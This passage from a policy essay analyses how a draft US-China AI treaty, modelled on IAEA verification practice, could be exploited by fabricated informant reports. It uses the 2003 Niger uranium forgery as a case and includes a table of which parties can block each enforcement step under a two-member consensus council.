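The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has long received allegations from one country about another. It divides its evidence into three streams: what a state reports about itself, what the agency collects, mostly through inspections, and everything else, including public sources and what governments volunteer about other countries (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Analysts compare the streams and reach conclusions about each country roughly once a year.

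Comparing reports with declarations and inspection results raises C, because a fabricator needs a story that fits records outsiders mostly can't see. It also lowers S. It has the least effect on a former employee who knows what the company declared. Honest informants may face delays, because a true report that nothing else supports may have to wait.

A spoiler could exploit the system in two ways. Newspaper articles and government tips belong to the same stream, so if an intelligence service gave a story to both a newspaper and a government, the story would seem to have two sources even though neither had passed a comparison with the other streams. A flood of planted articles would also use up analysts' time. The agency's software gathers large numbers of articles, posts and images twice a day and uses AI to rank their relevance, but analysts confirm or discard each item by hand, and some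 spend as little as five minutes a day on this.

A treaty body can expose a forgery within a month, but this does not protect the accused state if a powerful state can act without waiting for the finding. In February 2003 the IAEA received documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared their form, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. About two weeks later the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. They also gave other reasons for the war, so the documents may have made little difference.

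### What the draft treaty lets each power block

The draft AI treaty has the same problem. The table shows who can stop each step that might follow a false report, given that the two-member Executive Council decides by consensus.

| Step | The accused power | The other power | A member without a Council seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty body passes a report to both powers | Cannot block | Cannot block | Cannot block |
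| A formal request for clarification | Cannot block, and has to reply | Can start it | Can start it |
| A challenge inspection | Can block | Can block | Can request one, but has no vote |
| Approval of a medium-sized training run | Can withhold approval | Can withhold approval | Needs approval from both powers |
| A finding that someone broke the rules | Can block | Can block | No vote |
| Cyberattacks or strikes against a suspected project | Cannot block beforehand | Can act alone | Can act alone |

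The veto on inspections makes a fabricated report less likely to lead to one, which helps against rival companies that want to disrupt an American or Chinese competitor. It gives much less protection to members without a Council seat, who can object to individual inspectors but cannot stop an inspection that both powers want. The veto can also block inspections justified by an honest insider's report.

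The approval step is an easier target. According to Scher and colleagues, a medium-sized run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can withhold it. A rival company could therefore hold up a run with an allegation that worried only one government's inspectors, without any vote. Requiring inspectors to give written reasons by a short deadline would limit this, but they might then approve a run before they had finished checking an honest informant's claim.

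The same veto could also weaken protection for informants. Under the draft, punishing a whistleblower or revealing her identity is a violation, but the Council would have to find that it had happened. If such findings require consensus, as they appear to under the text, the government that punished her could block the finding.

The draft treaty lacks several of these safeguards. Article X, on informants and inspections, and Article XI, on disputes, set no penalty for knowingly false reports and no charge for abusive inspection requests. The Chemical Weapons Convention's emergency vote can't simply be copied, because it excludes the accuser and the accused, which would leave nobody to vote on a council of two. Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel for sensitive technical assessments, and the treaty could give such a panel the power to reject frivolous requests. The draft does better on routine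 checks. Continuous monitoring at declared data centres would make inspectors' presence there routine and let them quickly test a false claim about those sites, but it wouldn't help them test a report about an undeclared warehouse.

The most serious gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that a power that cannot get an inspection can still act alone. The veto does not prevent this outcome, which a hostile state would value most, and may encourage it by closing off the slower option of inspection. A power that acts alone must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but doesn't have to disclose what its evidence was or whether it came from a single source.

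Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but the United States and China might never accept that limit on their right to defend themselves. Daley's less restrictive proposal is that they agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection. Under such a rule, an uncorroborated report could lead to an inspection but not a cyberattack, which would sharply lower G for a state trying to provoke an attack. The rule would also slow the response to a report from an honest engineer who was the only witness to a secret training run.
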